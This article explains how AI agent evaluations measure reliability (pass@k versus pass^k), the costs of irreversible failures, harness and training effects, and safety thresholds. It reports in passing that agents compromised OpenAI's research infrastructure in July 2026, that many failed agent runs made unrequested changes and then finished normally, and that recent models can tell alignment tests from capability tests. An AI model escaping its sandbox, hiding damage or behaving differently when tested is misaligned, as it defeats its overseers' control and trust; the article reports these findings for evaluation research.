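The formula so far treats a failed attempt as a waste of money and nothing more. But an agent that sends a message to the wrong customer or pays the wrong supplier does harm as well. If each failure causes harm worth h,

expected price of a success = (a + v + (1 − p)h) / p

When h is $50 and checks are free, a success costs $952 with the weak model from the first example and $15 with the strong one. The weak model's 19 failures per success add $950, which far outweighs its low price.

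Often the agent can't try again. It should then act only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. If a correct payment saves $20 of staff time and a wrong one costs $500 to fix, the agent has to be right more than 96% of the time to save money. Its pass@10 is irrelevant because it gets only one attempt at each payment.

Other tasks allow only a few attempts. If a laboratory has enough of a rare sample for five experiments, each with a 20% chance of success, there is a 33% chance that all five will fail and use up the sample. Deadlines also limit attempts. If a run takes three hours and the work is due in eight, the agent can make only two attempts in a row. Running attempts in parallel allows more of them, but none will finish in time if a single run takes nine hours.

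Agents also have to predict what their actions will use up. In the warehouse simulation by Lin and colleagues, an agent makes 12 rounds of decisions over 24 weeks, and extra stock can bring in more revenue but takes up storage space. The models usually predicted their use of space better than a simple extrapolation from past use, but the extrapolation was often about as good at predicting their use of money.

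An agent can still get much of the value of persistence by rehearsing before an irreversible final step. It can redraft an email 20 times at little risk, because only sending it is irreversible. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Rehearsal can also reduce the amount of checking people have to do. If an automatic test reliably filters the weak model's drafts and a person reads only the one that passes, a success costs $3 instead of $22.

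Rehearsal helps only if it resembles the real task. In a sandbox, which is a copy of a system kept separate from the real one, an agent can delete the wrong records and start again. But an agent testing on a copied database won't see that a colleague changed the original this morning. GPT-6 Astra could practise its robot tasks because dropping a part in a simulation only uses up tokens. That practice would help with a real robot only as far as the simulated parts behave like real ones.

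Sandboxes can also fail to contain an agent. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that runs isolated training environments and restored it with much tighter restrictions. These changes led to a sharp drop in reinforcement learning while its teams adapted.

Actions are easiest to undo when they affect only data. Version control can restore earlier code, and a backup can restore a database, if somebody notices the error before too much new work depends on it. A bank may be able to recover a payment, but usually with some delay and expense. Information is harder to take back. OpenAI published a set of AI-produced mathematical results on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. The withdrawal corrected the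 record, but readers had already spent time on the proofs.

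## What does a one-shot score say about what an agent can do?

The number of attempts a task allows determines which score matters. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on each attempt at any task. Its pass@1 is 70%, the success rate a user should expect from one run per task. Its pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.3^5, or 99.8%. A user can achieve that rate if they can make five attempts and recognise a good one. Its pass^5, the chance that all five attempts at the same task succeed, is 0.7^5, or 17%, which shows how far a user can rely on the agent.

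An agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks would score 70% on all three measures. If a company gave either agent five different tasks picked at random, the agent would have about a 17% chance of solving all five. But the company could find out which tasks the consistent agent can do and give it only those, while it could never fully trust the erratic agent with any task.

### How reliable are current agents?

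The measure pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents serve the simulated customers of a shop and an airline. A customer-service agent should handle the same request correctly every time, however the conversation goes. If c of an agent's n runs on a task succeed, the standard estimate counts the groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in seven of ten runs of a task, only 21 of the 252 possible groups of five runs contain no failure, so the estimated pass^5 for that task is 8%. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all tasks. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o completed 61% of the shop tasks in one run, but only 25% in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 2%, so the model must have been quite dependable on some tasks.

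GPT-4o is very old, but newer models also have large gaps. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Li, Ko and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A run succeeded only if it left the company's database in exactly the right state.

| Model | Average success in one run | Tasks solved at least once in 20 runs | Tasks solved in all 20 runs |
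|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 84.2% | 3.2% |

(The pass^20 figures that Li and colleagues quote are higher for most models, for example 17.6% for Kimi-K3, because their formula gives partial credit for 19 successes out of 20.)

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 score almost the same in a single run, but they suit different users. GPT-6 Astra is much better for unsupervised work if a company knows which tasks it can do, while Kimi-K3 is better for someone who can check several attempts and discard the bad ones. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes pass@k as an upper bound on success and pass^k as a lower bound on consistent performance. These bounds are 25 points apart for GPT-6 Astra and 80 points apart for Kimi-K3.

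One-shot and many-attempt scores don't always rank models in the same order. Kimi-K2.6 solved more tasks at least once than Claude Opus 5 did, although its success rate in a single run was little more than half as high. The weakest models did badly on both measures. Mistral Large 3 succeeded in 4.7% of its runs and solved only 25.4% of the tasks at least once.

The scores for 20 attempts are also less useful here than in mathematics, because the software reset the database before every run. In a real company, the errors from a failed attempt remain. Li and colleagues examined almost 80,000 failed runs and found that 43% made changes the task didn't call for. In 81% of them, the agent changed something and then finished normally, so a user might not have known anything was wrong.

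Twenty successes out of 20 don't prove that an agent is safe to run unsupervised, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. Reliability can also vary with the kind of decision. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests multi-stage analysis in which the right decision may be to go ahead, divert or stop. GPT-6 Astra was completely consistent over three attempts on the "stop" tasks. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents never got every decision right three times in a row.

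Whether reliability is improving depends on how researchers measure it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose much faster than the paper's reliability score, which combines consistency, tolerance of faults and rewording, and how well an agent predicts its own failures.

Some of the slow progress comes from how Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separate consistency from success. If an agent completes a task in a share p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)^2. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect 1. When an agent's success rate rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, although most users would prefer the improved agent. The results for rewording are easier to interpret. Many models still did worse when Rabanser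 and colleagues rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, so a single score depends partly on the wording of the task.

By Rabanser and colleagues' standards, an agent that unpredictably fails 10% of the time may still be a useful assistant but is unacceptable without supervision.

### Can training raise one score and lower another?

Reinforcement learning can push pass@1 and pass@k in opposite directions. For mathematics and code, a model commonly writes several answers to each problem, a checker marks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 60 problems on one attempt and a 2% chance for each of 40 harder ones. Its pass@1 is 31% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises its chance on the easier problems to 90% but cuts its chance on the harder ones to zero, pass@1 rises to 54% and pass@256 falls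 to 60%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points after 128 attempts. Lucky guesses can't explain much of this. When the researchers read a base model's correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems it rarely solved, they found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of the problems. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, without adding new ones.

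*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) explains how training could make a model lose solutions it can occasionally find. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem and writes eight answers to it, all eight will be wrong 92% of the time. When that happens, the model learns nothing from that problem. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes its answers less varied, and the rare correct method may disappear before the checker rewards it.

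Zhou tested a remedy on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model got ordinary training on problems that the base model had solved at least once in eight tries. On the rest, the training kept it close to its original behaviour. The resulting model did better than one given only ordinary training, both with one attempt and with many, which suggests that the loss comes from a flaw in ordinary training that developers can avoid.

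Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can also extend what a model can do. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained in stages learned to solve every puzzle in an artificial family designed to require new strategies. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can get past its old limits, but that standard training rarely achieves this because the model produces no correct answers to the hardest problems and so has none to learn from.

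There is less evidence on agents. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a small model to search documents. Some questions needed two searches, such as first identifying a film's director and then finding the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each question, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 such questions and the untrained one solved 77.

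This could easily be chance, although Zhai and colleagues interpret it as a real expansion of ability. The trained agent gained five questions and lost one, but on mathematics problems without tools, where they expected no effect, it gained three and lost three. Their comparison with a model trained to imitate worked examples of the same questions is more convincing. That model solved only 73. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model missed, and missed one that the imitation-trained model solved.

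We therefore can't tell from a rise in pass@1 whether a new model can do more tasks or only does the old ones more reliably. The loss of coverage is also far from universal, since newer commercial models could solve more tasks than older ones in McFadyen and colleagues' tests.

### How much does the harness matter?

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no statistically significant difference in time horizon when Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code, or GPT-5 in Codex, instead of in METR's own harnesses. The test addressed a suspicion some people have that METR's time horizons are too low because its harnesses are simple. To see whether the differences could be chance, the researcher recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat METR's basic loop in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat METR's more elaborate harness in 14.5%.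 Raising Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

The commercial harnesses may have done no better because their makers designed them for users who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply. METR also used the general version of GPT-5, and the version trained specially for coding might have benefited more from Codex.

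The harness clearly affected the same Claude model's score in another comparison. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in the benchmark's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. This doesn't contradict METR's result, because the tasks and the simpler harness were different.

Harnesses can differ much more in how many tokens they use than in how often the model succeeds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the model scored 52.1% in a harness that used 256.9 million input tokens and 57.8% in one that used 3.9 million.

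Some apparent harness effects are noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score by four tasks out of 15, but rerunning an unchanged set-up could move a score by two. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) accounts for this variation by comparing harness changes with plain reruns. It finds real effects for particular pairs of model and harness, but no consistently best harness. It also cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so a poor score can result from a badly set-up test.

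The choice of harness may matter less for stronger models. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on software repairs range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. But the survey covers six harnesses for the older model and three for the newer ones, which alone would narrow the range.

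Changing the harness affects the ranking of models more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely rankings agree across harnesses, with higher values for closer agreement. The value was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, where the ranking was a poor guide to which model was better in general. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) finds that rankings usually stay roughly the same, and argues that a harness can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one. Models of similar strength are more likely to change places. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, found that the model Seed2.1 Pro did better in Codex on biology and chemistry but better in Claude Code on physics.

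### What improvements after training are worth

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much a model's score could rise after its main training had ended. They collected published results on tools, prompts, agent loops, methods of choosing between answers, and extra training on better data. For each improvement, they calculated the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation a model would need to do equally well without it.

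Toolformer, a small model that could use a calculator and a search tool, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so Toolformer's improvement was worth more than a 20-fold increase in training computation. Most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase, and any extra training they needed typically took less than 1% as much computation as the original training.

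These numbers apply only to particular benchmarks, because a calculator helps with arithmetic but doesn't improve a model at almost everything the way more training does. Some of the improvements made the model far more expensive to use. Picking the best of 100 answers with a verifier helped more on a mathematics benchmark than a 26-fold increase in training compute, but made each answer about 200 times as expensive. A follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, concluded that there was too little data to forecast such gains well and that the measure itself had problems.

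The 2023 figures are a poor guide to current models because several of the improvements are now built in. Models now reason step by step and call tools without special prompting, so evaluators can't get the same gains by adding those techniques again. McFadyen and colleagues showed that larger token budgets now matter more.

Cheap additional training can still improve a model's performance a lot. Li and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B with reinforcement learning in the software they built for their business tasks. Its success rate in a single run rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, about level with GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%. Anyone with enough computing power can do this to an open model after its release, and an evaluation of the original model would not show how well the retrained one performs.

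### Scores and safety thresholds

Safety evaluators often want to know whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a protected network. A low score from a single budget doesn't rule this out. If an agent fails ten times out of ten, its true chance of success could still be as high as 26%. Even if that chance were only 1%, an attacker who made 300 attempts would very probably succeed at least once. The attacker would also need to avoid being caught during the failures and to recognise a success, which is usually obvious in hacking.

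McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at both large and small budgets matter for safety, because they show what well-funded attackers could do and what people with few resources could do. If a score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is only a minimum estimate of what the agent can do.

One response is the "safety buffer" that Davidson and colleagues propose. Developers would introduce protective measures before a model reached a level of ability they considered dangerous, to leave room for improvements that people find later. Deciding how large the buffer should be is difficult because nobody can forecast those improvements well. More attempts also won't help if a model behaves differently under test. A November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of capability, often because the environment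 looks fake.

For everyday use, the danger is overestimating what an agent can do. A company that saw only the 20-attempt score would think Kimi-K3 could do 94% of the business tasks, although it completed only 13% of them on every attempt. Even a pass@1 score can be too high. In March 2026, METR found that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of recent agents' patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

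### Curves or a fixed budget?

McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report success over a range of budgets, state the rules of the test, and compare models at equal budgets. Suppose one model scores 40% with 1 million tokens and 45% with 10 million, while another scores 35% and 60% at the same budgets. A test at only 1 million tokens would rank the first model higher and would not show the second model's much larger improvement.

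There is also a good case for a fixed budget. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a paper from a company that develops security models, argues that a single fixed budget makes results reproducible and comparable, unlike the best-of-several scores that developers publish. The company's test allowed one attempt of five steps. Other researchers can easily repeat such a test, but five steps give an agent little chance to find and correct a mistake. The scores are useful for comparing agents under that limit, but they are very weak evidence of what the same agents could do with more time.

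Cost is the main obstacle to fuller reports. Measuring reliability as Li and colleagues did takes 10,140 runs per model, compared with 507 for a single attempt at every task. Measuring performance across a range of token budgets costs less than this suggests, because one set of long runs also gives the results for smaller budgets. A fixed, clearly stated budget is usually enough for a leaderboard of everyday coding agents. The long runs are worth their cost when deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, since an attacker may be willing to pay for them too.
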